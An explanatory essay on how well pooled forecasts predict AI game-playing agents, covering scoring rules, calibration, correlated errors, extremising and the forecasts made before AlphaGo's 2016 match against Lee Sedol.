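# How well aggregated forecasts predict the behaviour of AI game-playing agents

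## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

A game-playing agent is an AI system that chooses its own moves in a game such as Go, poker, Pokémon or a small economics experiment. An aggregate forecast pools many people's predictions about such an agent into one probability or number, in the hope that it will be more accurate than the individual predictions. It is not always more accurate. In Uberdude's poll *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 113 members of a Go forum voted on a five-game match between Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals alive, and AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. About 71% picked Lee, who lost 4–1.

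One match is weak evidence of how accurate pooled forecasts are in general, and better evidence is scarce. There appears to be no large tournament, with questions and scoring fixed in advance, in which experts forecast the moves of agents built on language models (the systems behind chatbots). The existing evidence comes from betting odds, forecasting sites, forum polls and laboratory experiments, which cover rather different questions.

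### Strength, progress and conduct

The Go poll was about strength, meaning who would win. Other questions are about progress, meaning how far or how fast an agent gets, such as when Anthropic's model Claude will finish the video game Pokémon Red. Questions about conduct concern the choices an agent makes, such as whether it will bluff or betray a partner who trusted it.

Someone who forecasts strength well may not forecast progress or conduct well, because the useful evidence differs. Strength can be forecast from ratings. In the Elo system used in chess, a 200-point lead implies an expected score of about 76%, so the main task is to estimate the rating, which is harder for a program that is still improving than for a person. Progress depends much more on particular obstacles. According to the 2026 blog post *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the game's last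 big cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months, largely because it failed to recognise the floor switches in a set of boulder puzzles. A forecaster could have judged the model's general ability correctly and still been far off about when it would finish the game. Cooperating and betraying are usually equally easy to carry out, so knowing how capable an agent is helps very little in predicting its conduct.

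A model's general ability does not reliably predict even its playing strength. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 language models' results in competitive Pokémon battles with their scores on 49 standard tests. The rank correlation with battle results averaged 0.45 across the tests and reached 0.77 for the most closely related one. Two underlying factors explained 91% of the variation in test scores but only 27% of the variation in battle results. Nobody seems to have scored the same forecasters on strength, progress and conduct, so the case against assuming that forecasting skill carries over between them rests so far on the evidence forecasters have to use, not on measurements of the forecasters.

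### Who forecasts, and how many forecasts become one

Forecasts come from domain experts, open crowds, superforecasters, bettors and, more recently, AI models that produce their own probabilities. Before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the journal *Nature* collected predictions from Go and AI specialists, in an article that Scientific American republished as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Open crowds are larger and less selected. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters. Superforecasters are people whom organisers have picked for their accuracy on earlier questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) contrasts superforecasters and the regulars of the forecasting site Metaculus, both trained populations, with traders on the betting market Polymarket, who select themselves and whose influence is proportional to their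 capital.

The simplest way to pool probabilities is to take their mean. Suppose five people give an agent a 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 5% chance of winning. The mean is 55%, and the median, or middle value, is 65%. The median is unaffected by how far the 5% forecast falls below the others, which helps if that forecaster misread the question but hurts if they knew something the others didn't.

The 71% in the Go forum's poll is the share of voters who picked Lee. It would be a mistake to score it as a 71% probability that he would win. If every member had thought Lee 60% likely to win, all of them would have picked him, and the unanimous vote would have hidden a good deal of doubt.

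Markets pool forecasts through price. A contract that pays $1 if the agent wins, and that trades at 30 cents, implies a probability of about 30%. Traders who think the true chance is higher have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Bookmakers quote odds instead. Odds of *a* to *b* against an event imply a probability of *b* / (*a* + *b*), so 4 to 1 against is 1/5, or 20%, and 5 to 1 against is 1/6, or about 17%. Carnegie Mellon University reported odds in this range against Libratus, its poker program, during a contest with professional players.

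Those percentages are slightly too high because a bookmaker builds in a margin. If the price on the human side implied 85%, the two sides would add up to 105%. The usual rough correction is to divide each side by the total, which turns 20% into about 19%.

None of these methods removes a mistake that all the forecasters share. If every forecaster underrates the program, the mean, the median and the market price will all be wrong in the same direction.

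### The Brier score

The standard way to score a probability is the Brier score. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines it, for forecasts *p* and outcomes *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

On a yes-or-no question, a Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Some papers, including *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018), add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no". This doubles the score, so the same forecaster gets 0.5. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

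The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes the true chance is *q* but announces *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* = *q*, so forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and no forecasting skill can reduce it.

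*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 scores from ForecastBench, a set of questions about real-world events: 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public, and 0.136 for the best language model when it could not see a crowd's forecast. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported an AI system that performed about as well as superforecasters. Scores differ little between good forecasters and depend far more on how difficult the questions are. When Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) closed, the pooled forecast of 181 people was 1%, and no human beat it. That forecast scores 0.0001, which is excellent, but it needed little insight because the crowd had already seen AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

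### Calibration, with ten forecasts

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. Among all the cases with a forecast of about 80%, the event should happen about 80% of the time (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*). Calibration differs from discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If agents win half their matches, someone who forecasts 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which matches an agent is more likely to win.

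Take ten invented forecasts about whether an agent will win a match or clear a level.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.76 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.16 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.02 |

The squared errors for the ten events add up to 1.94, so the Brier score is 0.194. Merkle and Hartman describe a way to split this score into three parts, which they trace to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Half of the events happened, and always forecasting that base rate would have scored 0.250. Miscalibration, the average squared gap between the stated and observed columns, adds 0.019. Discrimination subtracts 0.075, which brings the total to 0.194.

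A calibration curve plots the observed column against the stated one, and this forecaster looks overconfident at 70%. That could be chance, because a forecaster whose 70% was exactly right would still see two or fewer successes in four tries about 35% of the time. If one of the two failures had been a success, the observed frequency would be 75%, close to the stated 70%. The same change would lower the Brier score by 0.04, more than the gap between the public and the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Estimating the true frequency behind that one row to within about ten percentage points either way would take more than 80 forecasts of 70%.

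Real forecasts also rarely fall on a few round values. They come as 68%, 71% and 74%, and somebody has to sort them into ranges, or bins. Merging the 70% and 90% rows above gives an average forecast of 77% against an observed frequency of 67%, so half of the apparent overconfidence disappears without any change in the data. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that sorting 86 real forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, into nine, ten or eleven bins produces drastically different curves. To address this, they use an algorithm that chooses the bins by merging neighbours wherever the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises. They also add bands showing how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance.

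Even the bands depend on the assumption that the cases are independent. The five games between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol are not five independent tests of a crowd, because one misjudgement of the program's strength skews all five forecasts.

### Why an AI player is an odd thing to forecast

Unlike a day's weather or a championship match, a game played by an AI agent can often be repeated from the start hundreds of times, so forecasters can be asked to predict how often the agent makes a choice as well as what it will choose on one occasion. Suppose an agent cooperates at random 70% of the time. On a single choice, even a forecaster who knows this exactly can expect a Brier score no better than 0.21, the *q*(1 − *q*) from above. But if the same forecaster predicts the agent's cooperation rate over a thousand games, the share of its decisions in which it takes the cooperative option, the forecast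 will be very nearly right.

But the player keeps changing. To play a video game, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. Karten and colleagues found that leading models without a harness made essentially no progress towards the first major opponent in Pokémon Emerald, while five models reached that opponent using the team's harness. Even with the same harness, repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took anywhere from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) has a similar result for older games. Without such support, over three quarters of models often scored nothing on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

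A richer harness does not always help, though. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tested models on short text games with hidden rules and no images to misread. On the hardest games, the two models that could be compared directly did no better inside a full agent product than in a bare loop that passed observations and moves back and forth. But telling one of those models the rules raised its wins from 18 games out of 70 to 69. So a forecaster needs to know what the harness supplies and whether the agent would otherwise lack it.

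Often nobody can know in advance which model and tools an agent will have. Claude finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 as Opus 4.7, a newer model with new tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and with permission to press more buttons per turn. Nobody has established how the older versions would have done with the same setup. Anyone who forecast the date months earlier was forecasting a model release and a programmer's decisions about the setup, as well as how well the agent would play.

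Conduct has its own difficulty, and the prisoner's dilemma shows it best. Two players choose at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, in points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect, so it earns more either way. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If the game is played once, the textbook answer is to defect. Over many rounds, cooperating can earn more, because each player can punish the other for defecting in later rounds.

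In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents played ten rounds with these payoffs. Every agent was instructed to be strategic and maximise its payoff, and only the layout of the instructions varied. When both agents were GPT-5.2, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with a bulleted list than with a paragraph of prose. The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. So for some models, forecasters who have not seen the exact prompt are mostly guessing what it is.

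These agents often make the same choice each time they face the same game. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, ran the one-shot version on nine models, sampling each decision ten times. Eight defected essentially every time, and only the older GPT-4o mixed its choices thoroughly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) identifies the same tendency in earlier research, with play becoming more deterministic as models become more capable. This should make forecasting easier, provided the game and its wording don't change.

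Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave five models a game in which six players pay into a common pool to avert a disaster. In one condition the risk of disaster was zero, so paying in could only lose the player money, as cooperating does in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Four of the five models paid anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 were also in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, so at least one of them defects reliably in that game but pays into the pool in this one when there is no risk.

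## Before 2016: why averaging works and when a shared mistake defeats it

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* recounts the classic example of averaging, in which Francis Galton took 784 farmers' guesses at the weight of a slaughtered ox and found that the median was more accurate than the individual guesses. Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low, because their mistakes then mostly cancel. If nearly all the farmers had overestimated the ox's weight, the median would have been too high as well, however many of them took part.

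### The error of an average

The five forecasts used earlier (60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 5%) have a mean of 55%. If the agent wins, the five Brier scores average 0.2675, while the mean forecast scores 0.2025. If the agent loses, the individual scores average 0.3675 and the mean forecast scores 0.3025. The gap is 0.065 either way, which is the variance of the five forecasts.

For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals, minus the variance of their forecasts. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call this algebraic identity the "diversity prediction theorem". It means that the mean forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average, but it can still score worse than most of them. If the agent wins, four of the five people score better than the mean,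 because the 5% forecast pulls the mean down.

The identity also doesn't show how close the average will be to the truth. To estimate that, we have to separate the mistakes forecasters share from the ones they don't. Suppose each person's error, the gap between the forecast and the true chance of the event, is a bias *b* that is the same for everyone on every question, plus a remainder that averages zero over many questions. Let *s* be the typical size (standard deviation) of the remainder, and *r* the correlation between any two people's remainders.

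With *n* forecasters, the variance of the average remainder is the sum of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², all divided by *n*². That simplifies to *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). Adding the squared bias gives

expected squared error of the average = *b*² + *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Only the part divided by *n* shrinks as more people join. It comes from individual error, the part of each person's mistake that differs from the others'. The rest, *b*² + *s*²*r*, is shared error, and it stays the same for a crowd of any size. (The expected Brier score is higher than this by *q*(1 − *q*), the unpredictability of the event itself.)

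For example, let *b* = 0.15 and *s* = 0.2. The expected squared errors are then:

| Forecasters | Correlated remainders (*r* = 0.5) | Independent remainders (*r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.0445 | 0.0265 |
| 100 | 0.0427 | 0.0229 |
| 10,000 | 0.0425 | 0.0225 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the first ten forecasters provide nearly all the benefit of averaging, and going from 100 to 10,000 reduces the error by only 0.0002. A hundred independent forecasters would do far better than ten thousand correlated ones, but even their error can't fall below 0.0225, which corresponds to being 15 percentage points off.

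Forecasters can correct only one of the two kinds of shared error. A consistent bias, such as underrating every new program by 15 points, would show up in a long enough record, and they could then adjust for it. The other kind, the correlated remainder, covers mistakes that push the whole crowd up on one question and down on another, perhaps because everybody read the same misleading article. Past questions don't show which way the next such mistake will go. After a single match, nobody can tell which kind caused the error.

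### How many independent forecasters a crowd is worth

Another way to express the cost of correlation is to ask how many independent forecasters would do as well as the crowd, leaving aside the bias. The answer is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about 2. For 10,000 it is still about 2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985).

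Measured correlations between experts are often high. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell in a year, each using the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

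If the *Time* staff's errors were as strongly correlated as their forecasts, the 13 of them would count as about 1.6 independent people. But correlated forecasts don't prove correlated errors, since experts who are all correct also agree with one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds, compared with 0.77 among three language models. At 0.1 to 0.3, a very large crowd would count as roughly three to ten independent forecasters.

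Experts' judgments correlate because experts tend to see the same data, have similar training and use similar methods. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between two judges rises when their information overlaps and when they weight it similarly. It falls when the judges are less reliable, so a low correlation isn't good in itself. Broomell and Budescu also discuss Robin Hogarth's earlier result that adding a forecaster whose views differ from the group's can help more than adding the one with the best individual record.

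Shared mistakes are a particular worry in forecasts of a new game-playing agent. Outsiders often have little information beyond the developer's announcement and a few published games, so hundreds of forecasts may rest on almost the same evidence.

### When forecasters see each other's answers

Forecasts also become more alike when forecasters see each other's. Lorenz and colleagues tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in twelve groups of 12. They asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone at a computer, and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, with larger payments for closer ones. Between rounds, the students learned nothing about the others' answers on two of the questions, saw the group's average on another two, and saw everyone's answers on the remaining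 two.

Seeing other people's answers made the estimates converge without making the group significantly more accurate. The true value also tended to fall further toward the edge of the group's estimates, or outside them. The researchers gave a group 6 points if the truth lay between its two middle estimates and 0 if it lay outside the whole range. Groups whose members saw each other's answers scored about one point lower than groups whose members didn't. Their members still became more confident relative to the students who had worked alone.

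The error formula would predict this result if social influence mainly removes individual error, which averaging would have cancelled anyway. If social influence halved the individual part of the variance in the example above, the error of the average of 100 forecasts would fall only from 0.0427 to 0.0426, while the spread of the forecasts would shrink by about 30%. Someone looking only at the spread would wrongly conclude that the average had become much more accurate.

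The Zurich students shared a mistake even before they were shown any information. The researchers summarised the first estimates with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so limits the effect of very large ones. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. The ordinary mean was too high on all six, and on two of them it was more than 14 times the true value, because a few students had guessed far too high. The choice of average can therefore make a large difference to forecasts of open-ended quantities, such as the number of steps an agent needs to finish a video game.

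Discussion can make estimates more accurate, so forecasters need not always avoid it. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), students first answered 16 factual questions alone. Some of them then discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, giving reasons as well as numbers. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, while students who answered again alone did not improve on any.

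However, by the identity above, if people's estimates move closer together and their average stays the same, the typical person becomes more accurate but the average does not. So the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how people's first estimates are distributed and how far a few members dominate the network.

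### Extremising

Averaged probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute this partly to the limits of the probability scale. If the right forecast is 99%, nobody can be more than one point too high, but someone can be 99 points too low, so errors tend to pull the mean below 99%. The median avoids this problem. But forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence also move their answers towards 50%, which affects both the mean and the median.

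Suppose an agent starts with an even chance of winning, and five people each hold a separate piece of evidence that alone raises the chance to 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5, so someone who had all five should forecast about 88%, but the average of the five people's forecasts is only 60%.

Extremising tries to make up the difference by pushing the average away from 50%. The usual method works on the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Multiplying the log-odds by a number *a* greater than 1 turns the average *p* into

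*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

Baron and colleagues looked for the best multiplier on 80 two-option questions about international events, from a study with more than 2,000 recruits. For the mean forecast of the half who rated themselves less expert, the best multiplier was 3.08, which lowered the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139. For the more expert half, it was 2.43, which lowered the score from 0.187 to 0.148. A smaller multiplier makes sense for experts if they feel they are missing less information.

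These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the multipliers after they knew the outcomes. They also left out one question that seemed misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and extremising would have made it less accurate.

Suppose a crowd gives an agent a 20% chance of winning. Extremising the forecast by doubling its log-odds turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 16, or about 6%. The Brier penalty then falls from 0.04 to about 0.003 if the agent loses, but rises from 0.64 to about 0.89 if it wins. Doubling improves the expected score only if the agent's true chance is below about 13%, so it makes the forecast worse when the crowd has underrated the agent.

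Whether to extremise therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence differs. If the five people in the example had all read the same report, 60% would be the right answer, and extremising would count the report several times. Baron and colleagues assume that errors are equally likely to fall on either side of the best possible forecast, and they propose testing this in future work. They also mention later cases in which the best multiplier was below 1, meaning the average was already too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when to pull an average back towards 50%.

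Extremizing also requires choosing a multiplier, which *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives as a reason for scepticism. On geopolitical questions, forecasters can fit the multiplier to a long record of past results. Few comparable records exist for AI players, and a multiplier fitted to elections may not suit forecasts about them.

### Looking for a minority that knows better

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that can sometimes detect when the majority is mistaken, which neither a larger crowd nor a multiplier can do. People give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer.

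One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city in the state. A minority say no, probably because they know the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. The predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular.

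To see why this should work more generally, suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would say yes if it were yes. People know both figures but don't know which situation they are in, so their average prediction for the yes vote is between 60% and 90%. If the actual yes vote is 60%, it is below the prediction, and "no" wins with only 40% of the votes.

Across 490 test items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on questions about US state capitals, where it cut errors by 48%, compared with only 14% on general-knowledge questions. Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals to put 20th-century works into price bands. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of choosing a band above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time. Most of the professionals knew that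 expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person who relied on it. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

The method works only if some people on the panel have better evidence than the rest, and the panel has a reasonable idea of how opinion would divide under each possible answer. The researchers acknowledge that the method can select the wrong answer if the available evidence is misleading.

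Questions about AI players only sometimes meet these conditions. Before a match, engineers who have watched an unreleased program beat strong opponents may be like the respondents who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. They could vote for the program while expecting most outsiders to pick the human. But such engineers are few and may not be free to take part in a public poll. If nobody on the panel has the relevant evidence, the method has no informed minority to find. People may also have little idea how others would vote on an unfamiliar kind of agent.

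Applying the surprisingly popular method to the Go forum's poll would have required members' predictions of how others would vote, as well as their own votes. About 71% picked Lee Sedol. The method would have selected AlphaGo if members had predicted on average that 80% would pick Lee, but Lee if they had predicted 60%. In either case it would have selected a winner without giving a probability, so it could not have made the crowd's forecast better calibrated.

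### Acting a conflict out

Another approach is to change how people make their forecasts. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting what people decided in six real conflicts. Participants using unaided judgement read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists received the same material by email and could take as long as they liked. Role-players each took the part of one person in the conflict, met in groups and improvised until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. The group's decision served as its forecast.

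The conflicts were a protest by artists over government support, a proposed deal between a manufacturer and its distributors, a dispute over American football players' share of revenue, an investment decision at a steel company, a drug company's handling of a controversial product, and a nurses' pay dispute. The results below are percentages of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. "Chance" is the result of picking from the list at random.

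| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 (39) | 6 (18) | 29 (14) |
| Distribution deal | 33 | 5 (42) | 31 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Football pay | 25 | 27 (15) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Steel investment | 33 | 29 (21) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Drug policy | 20 | 34 (68) | 84 (19) | 76 (83) |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 (22) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
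| Average | 27 | 28 (207) | 37 (99) | 64 (158) |

The game theorists' advantage over unaided judgement comes entirely from the drug case. Without it, both groups average about 27%, slightly below chance, while role-play still averages 61%.

Pooling the game theorists' forecasts would not have made them accurate. In the steel case, 56% of them predicted that the company would buy no new plants, but it bought two. If that share reflects how game theorists in general would have answered, a larger sample would have been even more likely to have a wrong majority. The most common answer among the role-play groups was correct in five of the six conflicts, while the most common answer among the game theorists was correct in two.

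Green attributes the success of role-play to realism. Someone reasoning about a dispute from outside has to imagine how each side will react to the other, several moves ahead. In a role-play, people make an offer, take offence or give way, and the others have to respond. Game theory usually leaves out much of this interaction to analyse the choices. The drug case may have suited the game theorists because it involved no face-to-face bargaining with an opponent and because the company's board acted in its own interest, much as a textbook model would assume.

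Green's statistical tests treat the forecasts as separate observations, but the 158 role-plays concern the outcomes of only six conflicts, which is a small basis for these findings. If each conflict is counted once, role-play beat the game theorists in five of the six. Two equally good methods would produce a result at least that favourable to role-play about 11% of the time. Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. The conflicts were also not a random sample. Four came from earlier research by J. Scott Armstrong, who had already found role-play accurate on them, although it also did best on the two that Green added.

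The comparison may also be unfair to game theory. Of 558 people contacted, only 21 made forecasts, and several others objected that predicting real disputes is not what the theory is for. Students who rated the participants' explanations saw little sign of game theory in them, with an average rating of 2.2 out of 10. Green replies that the participants knew he was testing game theory, and that if they didn't use it, they presumably thought it wasn't useful or worth the effort. More experience and more time on the problem made little difference to their accuracy. A role-play forecast also took about six people on average, while a game theorist usually worked alone. Green estimates that the costs were still similar because students' time is cheaper.

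The results suggest that playing the game out is a better way to predict AI players than reasoning about what a rational player would do, though human role-players are a doubtful substitute for the AI. Students can stand in for nurses and managers because they react to offers and insults in much the same way, but they have no such insight into a language model whose choices may depend on how its instructions are laid out. Running the agent itself, with the same instructions and opponent it will face, is a closer equivalent of role-play.

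## 2016 and 2017: forecasts of the Go and poker matches

On 22 December 2015, Metaculus opened a question about Go, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none that October, but DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016. The crowd's forecast was 30% before the announcement and 90% afterwards, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post about prediction markets.

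The surviving record fits that account. When the question closed on 1 March, 131 people had taken part and the forecast stood at 90%. Metaculus also publishes a "baseline score", which averages a crowd's performance over the life of a question and is zero for a constant forecast of 50%. This crowd scored −4.4, and a forecast of 30% for five weeks and then 90% for five weeks would indeed score near zero. Forecasters stopped short of certainty partly because they disagreed about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count, and it had also taken place in the wrong year.

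### Forecasts for Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol, was much stronger than Fan Hui. Fan was a 2-dan professional on a scale that runs to 9, and the researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud placed him among the top 600 to 700 players in the world in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*. Lee was a 9-dan and had won more titles in the previous decade than any other player.

*Nature* published specialists' views on the day of the announcement, and Scientific American republished them. Two of the specialists from outside DeepMind gave forecasts for the March match. Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed the program that solved draughts, said he would put his money on the human. He pointed out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue began beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took another eight years to beat the world champion. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation,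 had heard more about AlphaGo and gave each side a 50% chance. David Silver of DeepMind said only that the team would be "very disappointed" to lose.

Most professionals expected Lee Sedol to beat AlphaGo. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Lee Sedol match schedule announced* quotes three 9-dan players, Ke Jie, Lee Changho and Kang Dongyoon, predicting that Lee Sedol would win. Yoo Changhyuk, head coach of the Korean team, expected an easy win for him if AlphaGo was still about as strong as it had been against Fan Hui, but said he didn't know how much it had improved. According to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Go professionals gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game, which would imply less than a 1% chance of winning the match if the games were independent.

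Lee was confident too, though his predictions weren't quite consistent. A member of the Go forum where Uberdude ran the poll recalled an interview in which Lee gave himself about an 80% chance of winning any one game. That implies only a 33% chance of winning all five, yet Lee had said he was sure of a clean sweep. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reports that on 8 March, the day before the first game, he heard an explanation of AlphaGo's algorithm and said a 5–0 result was now unlikely, though he still expected to win.

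The forum poll asked for a score as well as a winner:

| Predicted result | Votes |
|---|---|
| Lee wins 5–0 | 29 |
| Lee wins 4–1 | 35 |
| Lee wins 3–2 | 16 |
| Too close to call | 10 |
| AlphaGo wins 3–2 | 5 |
| AlphaGo wins 4–1 | 12 |
| AlphaGo wins 5–0 | 6 |

This tally slightly overstates the forum's accuracy because the poll stayed open after play began. Between Uberdude's count after the first game and the final tally, votes for an AlphaGo win by any margin rose from 17 to 23, and votes for a 5–0 win by Lee rose from 28 to 29. After the match, Uberdude congratulated the 7 people who had predicted the exact score, a group that has since grown to 12. If the seven votes added to the first two counts were the only late ones, Lee's share before the match was about 75%, not 71%.

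One member's vote for Lee left out much of what that member expected. The member thought the two sides had nearly equal chances, but said that a bet on AlphaGo to win 5–0 would be the better gamble. The member reasoned that the best humans are close in strength because they are all near a human limit. A program has no such limit, so it was unlikely to be that close to them in strength, and whichever side was stronger would probably win easily.

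Bettors and open crowds gave AlphaGo a better chance. Forum members reported even odds (about 50%) on BitBet, a Bitcoin betting site. One member called this very good value for anyone backing Lee. Another warned that BitBet had suspended payouts, so the odds may have reflected doubts about the site as well as about the match. The final forecast on Good Judgment Open was 98% for AlphaGo, but it was made after play had started. People who later looked up the forecasts for 8 March reported a consensus of 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on a similar Metaculus question. Both had been fairly stable since early February.

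The open crowds favoured the side that won, while the professionals and the Go forum favoured the side that lost. Extremising would have improved the crowds' forecasts but made the professionals' forecast worse.

Some superforecasters also forecast the Go match poorly. In comments on Good Judgment Open, one lowered their forecast for AlphaGo from 10% to 5% and said this was among the five most confident of about 50 current forecasts. Another gave 8%, but admitted that part of that figure was "playing the game". When asked whether they would accept a bet on Lee at 3 to 2, which would be profitable if AlphaGo's chance was below 40%, this forecaster said yes in principle but no in practice. Someone later recalled that superforecasters as a group gave AlphaGo around 20%, but no separate record of their consensus seems to be public.

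### Five published games

Nearly everyone who explained a forecast started from AlphaGo's five official games against Fan Hui. Kang reviewed the game records and found huge mistakes in standard positions. In the early posts under Uberdude's poll, Hyperpape, a forum member who voted for Lee to win 4–1, thought AlphaGo hadn't shown enough strength in those games to beat Lee, but that five months of training might make it strong enough. Yoo's forecast also depended on comparing AlphaGo's play in those games with the level needed to beat Lee.

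Many of the forecasters had also relied on the same expert, so their separate forecasts rested largely on shared evidence. Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional, reviewed the games in a video and found weaknesses in AlphaGo's timing and its sense of how the value of stones changes. The superforecaster who gave 5% cited Kim at length, and the person arguing for a higher figure had watched the video too. Uberdude recommended it on the Go forum, where other members were discussing it. *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, by the Go programmer Kierulf, listed it first among the sources for a forecast that Lee would lose a game or two but win the match. Kierulf noted that five games gave only a limited view of the program.

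They seem to have read that evidence correctly. The forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal* gives ratings on DeepMind's extension of a public Go rating scale:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| Lee Sedol | about 3,600 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 3,739 |

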